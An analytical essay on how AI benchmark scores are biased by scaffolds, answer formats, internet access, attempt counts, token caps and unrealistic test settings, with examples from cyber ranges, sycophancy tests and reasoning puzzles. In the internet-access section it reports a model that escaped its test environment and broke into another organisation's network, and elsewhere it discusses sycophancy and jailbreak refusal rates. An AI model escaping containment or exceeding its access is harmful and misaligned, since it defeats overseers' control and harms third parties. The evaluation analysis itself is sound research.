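Tuning a scaffold can inflate a score through luck, just as rewriting a prompt can. Suppose a developer tries ten scaffolds on the same 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every one of them. If the results are independent, the best of the ten will score about 61% on average. Even a scaffold that also works on new tasks may suit the test better than ordinary work. Naptime relies on a program that can confirm a crash. Someone who asks a model whether a contract is fair has no such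 check and would gain much less from repeated tries. Most people never build a scaffold, so a score achieved with a carefully tuned one overstates how well the model will perform for them.

### Safety scores and answer formats

Scaffolds also affect safety tests, which measure how a model tends to behave. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. It scored 60,112 answers, which the models gave either directly or through one of three scaffolds. When answering directly, the models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time.

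| Scaffold | Change in the safety score |
|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 points |
| A second copy of the model criticises the draft | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce: separate calls answer parts of the question, and a final call combines them | −7.3 points |

Much of the drop in measured safety under map-reduce came from the way it altered the questions. Three of the four tests were multiple choice, and the scaffold usually failed to pass the answer options to the model calls that did most of the processing. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions, four of the five models tested regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 regained nothing. Averaging also obscures changes in opposite directions. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

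The scaffold with a critic had opposite effects on two kinds of question in the same test of social bias. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that can be answered from the accompanying text, but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions where the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. The critic apparently made the models more cautious, and a test containing only the second kind of question would have shown an improvement.

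Gringras then gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended answers scored 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, 5.7 higher on truthfulness and 4.8 higher on social bias. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they scored 9.2 points lower.

These signs make sense if the list of options acts as a hint. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the model only has to recognise the right answer, so its score will tend to overstate how often it could produce that answer unaided. On a sycophancy test, the list shows the model the flattering answer, which may make it look more sycophantic than it would be in ordinary conversation. But a program graded the multiple-choice answers and another AI model graded the open-ended ones, so some of the difference may come from the grading.

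The question format can change which model scores higher. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy better than Opus 4.6 on multiple-choice questions (57% to 42%), but Opus did better on open-ended ones (75% to 60%). Either developer could therefore cite an accurate figure to claim that its model is better.

### Internet access

Cutting a model off from the internet can make a test too hard, because real users and attackers can look things up. AISI lists internet access among the aids that bring out a model's abilities. Many of GAIA's questions require web browsing, so a model without internet access would fail some of them however capable it was.

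Giving a model internet access can make the same test too easy. The answers to the GAIA questions that Starace used are public, so a model searching for help could find them. Starace argues that memorising answers during training wouldn't explain why scores vary so much between scaffolds. Looking answers up could explain it, though, since a scaffold with a better search tool would find them more often. Starace documents no case of this, so it is only a possible source of bias.

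Internet access can raise a model's score by letting it do legitimate research or look up the test's answers, and comparing its scores with and without the internet doesn't separate the two effects. If a model scores 40% offline and 70% online, the rate for real users, who have the internet but no answer key, could be anywhere in between. A third run, with the internet on but the pages containing the test's answers blocked, would narrow this down. If the model then scores 62%, legitimate research added 22 points and looking up answers added 8. Even the offline score may be too high if the model memorised some answers in training.

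Writing new tasks prevents models from looking up published answers. Meta did this for CyberSecEval 2 by generating the programs artificially. But artificial tasks can have their own faults, such as the easy crashes that inflated the Naptime scores.

Testers also need to check that an isolated model stays isolated. Booz Allen describes a 2026 incident in which a model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's network.

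### How much elicitation is enough

AISI wrote its protocol for elicitation experiments because methods were inconsistent and carried over poorly from one model or task to another. The protocol is a checklist that treats each attempt to improve a model's performance as an experiment. Researchers choose a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot. They keep test data from leaking into the development of prompts and scaffolds. They also look for obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and try the prompting techniques that might help. They report what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

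This guards against both careless testing and inflated results, but it doesn't settle when researchers should stop. AISI describes elicitation as partly a craft and expects some of its advice to change with experience. The right stopping point depends on the attacker, and AISI notes that attackers differ in technical skill, ability to judge a model's answers and access to computing power.

AISI also suggests using elicitation for forecasting, since what a model can do today with a lot of help may indicate what later models will do with little. A score produced for this purpose would overstate what an amateur can do with the model now.

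For comparisons between models, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring answers in the same way, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find each model's best performance. A prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what that model could do with a better one. The Network asks testers to record every change they make to a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Booz Allen's identical conditions are useful for comparing bare models, but they can't show which model would be most dangerous with a scaffold built for it.

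### Academic papers on old models

Academic researchers often test models well behind the best available, with little elicitation. *Frontier Lag*, by Gringras and Misha Salahshoor, measures how common this is. They searched 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and coding. An AI model extracted the details from the abstracts, and from the full text of 4,766 papers. For each paper with enough data, Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the strongest model tested with the strongest available at the time.

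The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best models, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. But fewer than one in five of the full texts gave a test date, so the audit assumed that the other papers' tests took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. The audit is convincing evidence that papers lag behind the best models, but the size of the lag is much less certain.

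Many papers also leave out how they set up the model. Of the full texts that covered models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% stated whether it was on. Of those that covered models that could use tools, only 5.6% stated whether tools were on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. Generalizing this way is reasonable when an old model without tools succeeds at a task, but if such a model fails, that shows very little about what a current model with tools could do.

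*Frontier Lag* found no sign that critics choose weak models in order to get failures. Papers with negative conclusions were no further behind than papers with positive ones: the estimated difference was −0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20. Slow publication and the cost of access to the best models might explain the lag, but the audit didn't test either explanation. It also didn't repeat any of the evaluations with newer models, so it can't show how many of the papers' conclusions would change.

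## Number of attempts and token budgets

Two testers can give the same model the same tasks and scaffold and still publish very different scores if one counts a single attempt and the other counts the best of sixteen, or if one stops the model after a few thousand tokens and the other lets it use millions.

### Three ways to count attempts

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

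pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

If tries are independent, a model that succeeds on 10% of single tries has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten, while a model that succeeds on 90% has a 35% chance of succeeding on all ten.

Both results hold only if every task is equally hard for the model. If half the tasks are impossible for it and it succeeds 20% of the time on the other half, its single-try rate is still 10%, but its pass@10 is 45% instead of 65%, and its pass@k can't exceed 50% however many attempts it gets. Uneven difficulty raises pass^k. If a model always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, its single-try rate is 90% and its pass^10 is 55% instead of 35%. So if a developer publishes only a pass@1 score, the formulas give an upper bound on pass@k and a lower bound on pass^k, as long as the attempts are independent.

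*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an AI agent completes a task on all k tries, to measure how consistently agents handle customer service. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o was evidently reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

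Testers usually make more than k attempts at each task and estimate pass@k from all of them. If *c* of *n* attempts succeed, the standard estimator, from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, k) / C(*n*, k)

averaged over the tasks. C(*n*, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from *n*, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. The matching estimator for pass^k is C(*c*, k) / C(*n*, k), the share that contain only successes. With one success in ten attempts, half of all possible groups of five include the success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed 10% into the simple formula gives 41%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, and on average it gives too low a figure.

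### Who needs which measure

Pass@k suits an attacker who needs one success, can make k tries and can recognise the one that worked. Someone looking for memory errors on their own computer meets all three conditions, because software can detect the errors automatically. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic used such software when it searched Firefox with Opus 4.6, and that all 112 bugs it sent to the browser's developers were real. Anthropic had no comparably reliable check for errors such as a login page that admits the wrong person, because they don't cause a crash. An attacker on a live network may also get only a few tries before somebody notices.

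A buyer who wants an agent to process refunds or change bookings needs a measure closer to pass^k, often with a large k. An agent that handles 99.9% of requests correctly has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a mistake.

Extra attempts add little for a user who can't tell good answers from bad ones. Chen and colleagues measured this with Codex-S, an early code-writing model, on 164 programming problems. It solved 37.7% with one attempt each (pass@1). With 100 attempts per problem and tests to pick out a working program, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, so about five-sixths of the gain was lost without the tests.

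Companies that search for security flaws with current models face a similar problem. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, Palo Alto Networks had a false-positive rate of about 30%, which fell as it taught the models about the software they were searching. Cisco wrote that wrong claims were common enough to make unreviewed output "worthless". It got better results by instructing the models to make checkable claims and then check them.

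Pass@k can also hide a large difference between two models. Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. A tester who asked only whether each model ever succeeded would have rated them equal.

### Attempts in companies' reports

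Developers count attempts differently, even for the same kind of test. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the measure used for each of about fifteen cybersecurity tests. The last column of the table below shows what a model would score under each measure if all the tasks were equally hard and it had a 10% chance of solving each one in a single try.

| Test | Measure | Score of a 10% model |
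|---|---|---|
| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks (hacking exercises with a hidden text to retrieve) | pass@1 | 10% |
| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI runs it | pass@1 | 10% |
| Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, on flawed blockchain contracts | pass@8 | 57% |
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks | pass@12 | 72% |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | pass@16 | 81% |

OpenAI's description of its capture-the-flag score is ambiguous. OpenAI runs 16 attempts at each exercise and records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If this means the best 12 of the 16, a success in any of the 16 attempts would count, and the score would be pass@16.

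Counting many attempts makes sense in a test for danger, since a patient attacker will make many. But a pass@16 score is misleading when someone compares it with another company's pass@1 score or cites it as evidence that a model is dependable. It also gets close to its maximum early, which hides later progress. If all the tasks are equally hard, a model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts already has a pass@16 of 99%, so a successor that succeeds every time would score only one percentage point higher.

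### What a success costs

A developer can also exclude failed attempts from the cost. When Anthropic searched the OpenBSD operating system, the run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. But Carlini and colleagues explain that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Anthropic's thousand runs cost just under $20,000 in total.

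The larger figure is the better guide for someone who wants to find one flaw this serious. It is too high for someone who values every finding, because the search turned up several dozen others. If there were about 40 findings, each cost around $500. Neither figure includes the staff time needed to check the reports. A second search on the same budget might miss the flaw. Anthropic told its agents to start from different files, so the thousand runs were not all attempts at the same task and don't give a reliable success rate for this flaw.

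AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, recommends a measure that avoids the problem:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

If ten runs cost $20 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $100, because the failed runs count too. This cost also depends on when the tester stops each run. It is lowest at some intermediate point, because stopping too early produces few successes and stopping too late wastes money on runs that have already gone wrong.

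Critics of Anthropic can make the same mistake. The single call that found the FreeBSD flaw in Fort's first experiment was very cheap, but its price doesn't include the cost of finding the right function to examine. The cost of Fort's later scan of the whole kernel is a fairer comparison.

### AISI's token cap

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated each model's time horizon on hacking tasks at a success rate of 80%. AISI stopped every attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that models could be compared across years, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what they can do.

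The cap also keeps the tasks from becoming too easy. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the cap.

Almost any serious attacker can afford larger budgets. In the tests with Irregular, AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens, and the average run cost about $10. Roughly 8% of the tasks could be solved only with 10 to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. A score measured under a token cap is therefore a valid lower bound on what an attacker with more tokens could do, but it may be well below what that attacker could achieve.

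AISI allows 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, forty times the cap on the shorter tasks. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", also includes operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview in April, for *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and a newer version in May.

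| Complete solutions | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |

The difference between three and six successes in ten could easily be chance. The first version's failure on Cooling Tower also doesn't show that it was bad at attacking operational technology, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before. (AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which the next section covers.)

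In April, AISI reported that the first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and in May it expected further gains beyond that budget, especially for recent models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) supports this only in part. It counts a model as levelling off if, at the rate of improvement measured near the token limit, a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high average number of steps, though short of the maximum. For that model and scaffold, more tokens alone would probably have added little.

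### Whether the cap hides growth

The cap probably doesn't shorten every model's horizon by the same factor, which would distort the measured doubling time. AISI finds that the tokens a task requires rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are where new models make their progress. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a cap of 2.5 million would have left every model with no complete solutions and hidden the improvement between generations.

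Newer models also make better use of a large budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares horizons at two budgets for models released over the previous year. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The growth trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million.

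Both doubling times are much shorter than the 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February at the same 2.5-million-token cap. That estimate covered models since late 2024 and predated Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the estimated doubling time depends on the period covered as well as the token budget.

The cap therefore understated the growth in what a well-funded user could do, though the size of the error is uncertain. In May, the longest task in AISI's set took an expert 12 hours. Unless AISI has added longer ones, the 14-hour horizon comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the data. The comparison also covers only one year and one kind of task. The slower trend is still the right one for estimating what models can do for the price of 2.5 million tokens.

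On tasks other than hacking, the value of extra tokens varies widely. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five other benchmarks with token budgets well above the usual limits.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
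| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains in software engineering were small partly because the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but the models still gained almost nothing from one hundreds of times larger.

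The gain from resubmitting answers on Humanity's Last Exam depends heavily on feedback. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was right. Resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone asking a hard factual question doesn't know the answer and so can't provide this feedback, which means the higher score overstates what the model would do for them. A hacker's model does get feedback, because each attack either works or fails.

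Even the runs without feedback counted as successes if any answer in the series was correct. McFadyen and colleagues also tried counting only the first or last answer, which they consider arguably closer to real use. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models would reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one.

### Ceiling and floor

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, the most it can do, and hide its floor, what it does every time. The test has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. The Google researchers asked 18 models each question six times, without giving them tools.

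Their strictest measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four versions correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

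Astra leads Opus by less than 7 points on a single try (pass@1) and by more than 29 points on the strictest measure, so a buyer who looked only at pass@1 would miss most of the practical difference between them.

The floors would be even lower if mistakes were independent across attempts. At their single-try rates, Astra would then get all sixteen answers right only 70% of the time, and Opus only 23%. The actual figures are higher because models tend to fail the same questions repeatedly. Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 differ by only 0.4 points, so it gets nearly every question either always right or always wrong, and asking again hardly helps. Opus is less consistent, with a gap of 6.4 points. Refusals also lowered Opus's family score by 4.4 points.

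Kelly and colleagues' headline figure is the gap between family pass^4 and family pass@4. Family pass@4 gives full credit if any of 16 answers across the four versions is right, and even Flash-Lite scores 98.8% on it. The gap therefore mostly reflects the floor, family pass^4. Comparing pass@4 with pass^4 on individual questions better shows how erratic a model is.

The test also underestimates how reliable models are on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. Kelly and colleagues made the opposite selection for the human results, dropping any family whose original question fewer than three of four people had solved. On the original questions that remained, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, below the 96% to 98% that the five best models scored on the full test. Nobody asked the same person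 a question repeatedly, so there is no human floor to compare with the models'. The test is good evidence that current models have persistent weaknesses, especially in vision, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers, but it doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people.

Reasoning effort, which affects how many tokens a model spends thinking, mainly raised the lower bound. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 from 63.1% to 80.5%, while its family pass@4 stayed close to 100%. A tester who measured only pass@4 would have concluded that the extra thinking made little difference. Higher effort added 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but only 3 on vision.

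### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

A test can require many correct steps in a row within a single attempt. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every one. Their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and the Apple researchers took this as a sign of a deeper limit on the models' reasoning.

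*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that limits on output length had caused some of the failures. A 15-disk puzzle takes 32,767 moves. When the critics asked several leading models of the time for a short program to print the solution, the models nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

Output limits may explain failures on the largest puzzles, but they don't explain the collapse at eight disks. The eight-disk solution takes 255 moves, well within the models' limits, and the Apple researchers found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40. In a later retest, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens for a Tower of Hanoi solution. The models never ran out, and the paper concluded that tokens were not the main constraint. The critics had a stronger case about another of Apple's puzzles,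 River Crossing. Some of the puzzle's starting positions had no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also notes, so failing them is not evidence about a model's ability.

The program is not decisive evidence of reasoning either, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could reproduce the solution from memory. Writing the program and listing the moves also test different things. A list is correct only if every move is, which makes it a pass^k test with k in the hundreds. A model that chooses each move correctly 99% of the time, whatever the puzzle's size, would complete a five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, an eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time and a ten-disk puzzle almost never. A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse in reasoning. The low scores did show that these models couldn't reliably carry out hundreds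 of steps unaided, but they were a poor guide to what the same models could do if they were free to write and run a program.

These results all come from models available in 2025 or earlier. *Humanity's First Exam* offers some related evidence about current models, because its mathematical and algorithmic group includes tasks that require following rules for manipulating symbols. Kelly and colleagues report a family pass^4 of 98.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in that group. But the questions are short, and people typically need about a minute for each, so the high score doesn't establish that Astra could write out hundreds of moves without a mistake.

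## Missing obstacles, head starts and human comparisons

The setting of a test can also make it easier or harder than the real task. A simulated company may be easier to attack than a real one because it has no security staff, but harder because it has no careless employees to trick. Many realistic tests are easier than the real task in some ways and harder in others, so their scores are biased both upward and downward.

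Let *u* be the number of points that unrealistic advantages add to a score, and *d* the number that unrealistic handicaps take away. Then

target quantity = score − *u* + *d*

Suppose a model scores 60%, the advantages add 0 to 30 points, and the handicaps subtract 0 to 20. The target quantity is then between 30% and 80%. The two biases might cancel, but a tester who says they do is assuming they are equal in size.

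Often nobody can put limits on *u* or *d*, but it still helps to check a claim against each separately. Only the advantages cast doubt on a claim that a model can do something, and only the handicaps cast doubt on a claim that it can't.

### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest cyber range AISI had built. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the set-up. The company keeps its corporate, management and research systems separate. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that monitors individual machines for malicious activity. Each model started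 on an attacker's computer with network access but no login. AISI told it only its goal, which was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's administrator.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

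EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so it is reasonable to leave that run out. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts the 95% lower limit on its success rate at 78%. The limit for GPT-6 Astra is 76% without the interrupted run, or 66% if that run counts as a failure. These limits apply only to further attempts on Zero Energy, not to other company networks, because the test covers only one network.

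News reports favored the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Even so, the result surprised AISI, which had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

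Designers of cyber ranges usually plant a way in, but AISI did not. This makes a success more impressive, because the models had to find a route that the designers didn't know about. It also makes a failure harder to interpret, because there might be no route to find. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures became informative only once the Astra models had shown that the network could be broken into.

### Advantages and handicaps

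The largest advantage was probably the lack of defenders. The protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to an attack. In a real company, a security team that noticed the intruder could disconnect machines and reset passwords, and it would have had 15 hours to do so in the median GPT-6.2 Astra run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that this matters. In separate tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52% of evasion tasks, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Zero Energy left out most of an obstacle on which the newer model had hardly improved.

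AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes login secrets harder to steal, because it worked badly inside the simulation. The models were trying to steal a login secret, so this may have removed a relevant obstacle. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, some of which might have fixed flaws that the models used.

The models also had an unintended head start. A mistake in the router's configuration let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first taking over the company's outward-facing machines. Real companies misconfigure routers too, and finding the mistake took some skill. But the result can't show how often the models would have got past the outward-facing machines if they had needed to.

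The small network makes the test easier because an attacker has fewer places to search. But Zero Energy also has no real users to deceive and none of the neglected old systems that attackers often exploit, which makes the test harder. It runs entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations use cloud services to manage logins. AISI calls this setup unusual, and it could make the test either easier or harder.

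AISI says that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human steering the agent might have improved the models' performance. The Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so these changes could not have raised their success rate much, but they could have made the attack faster or cheaper, or let the models break into a harder network. The changes could also have helped GPT-5.6 Sol succeed where it failed.

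| Claim | Does the result support it? |
|---|---|
| The Astra models can take over a hardened network like this one if nobody is defending it and they can reach its internal services | Yes. AISI observed it |
| They are far better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, for models working alone with AISI's scaffold |
| They can break into a well-defended company from outside | No. The advantages may explain the success |
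| They can't break into a well-defended company | No. AISI didn't test this, and a better scaffold or a human partner might help |
| GPT-5.6 Sol can't help anyone take over such a network | No. AISI didn't measure how much the models help a human attacker |

The comparison between the three models is more reliable than any claim about real companies, because the same missing obstacles made the task easier for all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed this easier version, so it would probably fail against active defenders on its own.

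The result is also more worrying for some organisations than for others. The main advantage on the list, the absence of defenders, is realistic for a company that has nobody watching its network, so such a company can't dismiss the result for that reason. A bank with a security team on duty all night has much better grounds for treating the result as an overestimate. Irregular's conclusion that GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack "fully hardened targets" also suggests that strong defences make a difference, although its targets were different systems.

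### Disabled safeguards

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested all three models with their cyber safeguards off. This is better treated as a choice of what to measure than as one of the advantages. The test measures what the models can do, whereas a test with safeguards on would measure what a customer can get from OpenAI's product. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) accordingly warns that the results don't describe the models as the public uses them.

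OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also monitors use and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky.

Multiplying these figures by the Zero Energy success rate would not give a valid estimate of the danger from the public product. The 8.5% figure is too low as an estimate of an attacker's chance of eventually getting help, because the attacker can reword a refused request. But a whole attack takes hours and tens of millions of tokens, and the attacker would have to keep the model cooperating and avoid the monitoring throughout. A test of the product would have to try the whole attack with every safeguard on.

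The version without safeguards is the right one to test if the worry is that someone steals the weights, an insider misuses the model, or the model acts against its developer's wishes. It is also relevant to OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating, which the next section discusses.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Zero Energy is easy to score, since a model either recovers the password hash or doesn't. Testers prefer such tasks because a program can score them cheaply and consistently. But models may be unusually good at them, because developers train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. A benchmark made of these tasks then overstates how well the model does at work in general.

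METR's November 2026 update gives some idea of how models' performance varies with the type of task. Kinniment and colleagues found that, on coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. The horizon of up to 27 hours also comes from tasks with checkable answers. METR then added tasks that require more judgment, two of which are described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

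Two tasks are limited evidence for a conclusion about judgment. Knowing how many human-designed evaluations METR's staff would have found useful would help us interpret the failure on the first task. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Still, the results are evidence against treating the 27-hour horizon as the length of research project that a model could carry out alone.

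An automatic check can also accept work that a person would reject. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix problems in real software, and a fix counts if it passes the project's tests. In March 2026, METR reported in its research *Notes* that the software's maintainers would not have accepted about half of the passing fixes. If a model passes on 80% of tasks and maintainers would accept half of those fixes, it produces usable fixes on 40% of tasks.

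This correction may go too far, because maintainers sometimes reject working fixes from people too, and a human programmer would get the maintainer's comments and try again. METR therefore cautions that benchmark scores can make agents look more useful than they are "without more elicitation or human feedback". The automatic check raises the score relative to usable work, while the lack of a chance to revise lowers it.

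### Defective items and leaked answers

Some test items are defective, with a wrong answer in the key or a missing piece of information, so that even a perfect model fails them. Others have leaked, so a model can answer them from memory. Suppose a share *b* of the items is defective, a separate share *ℓ* has leaked, and the model gets every leaked item right. If its true success rate is *p*, its average score is

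score = *ℓ* + (1 − *ℓ* − *b*) × *p*

With 10% of the items defective and 10% leaked, the two faults cancel for only one kind of model.

| True success rate | Score | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| 50% | 50% | none |
| 80% | 74% | −6 points |

The test overstates the ability of weak models and understates that of strong ones. A developer whose models actually improved from 20% to 80% would measure a gain of 48 points instead of 60. So even if the biases cancel for today's model, they may not cancel for its successor.

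Defective tasks especially distort time horizons. If a fifth of the longest tasks are defective, a model that completes 60% of the sound ones scores only 48% across all of them. This is just below the 50% that defines the horizon, so the model's measured horizon is shorter than those tasks. METR has removed flawed tasks from its suite partly for this reason.

A leak is only one possible reason for a lower score on new items. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a technology company's commentary, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on browser software, but 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws found in the previous three months. Part of the 61-point gap may come from descriptions of older flaws in the model's training data. But the new flaws may also be harder, especially as the rebuilt version was meant to separate models that the original no longer could.

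A tester could separate the two causes by running both versions on an older model whose training ended before any of the flaws became public. If the older model did equally well on both, a leak would become the more likely explanation of GPT-6 Astra's drop. If it also did much worse on the new version, the new version's greater difficulty would explain at least part of the drop.

### Saturated tests

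A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra saturated three well-known tests, scoring 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. These scores are good evidence that the model can do the tasks, but they provide little evidence of how much more it can do or how far it leads any other model near the top.

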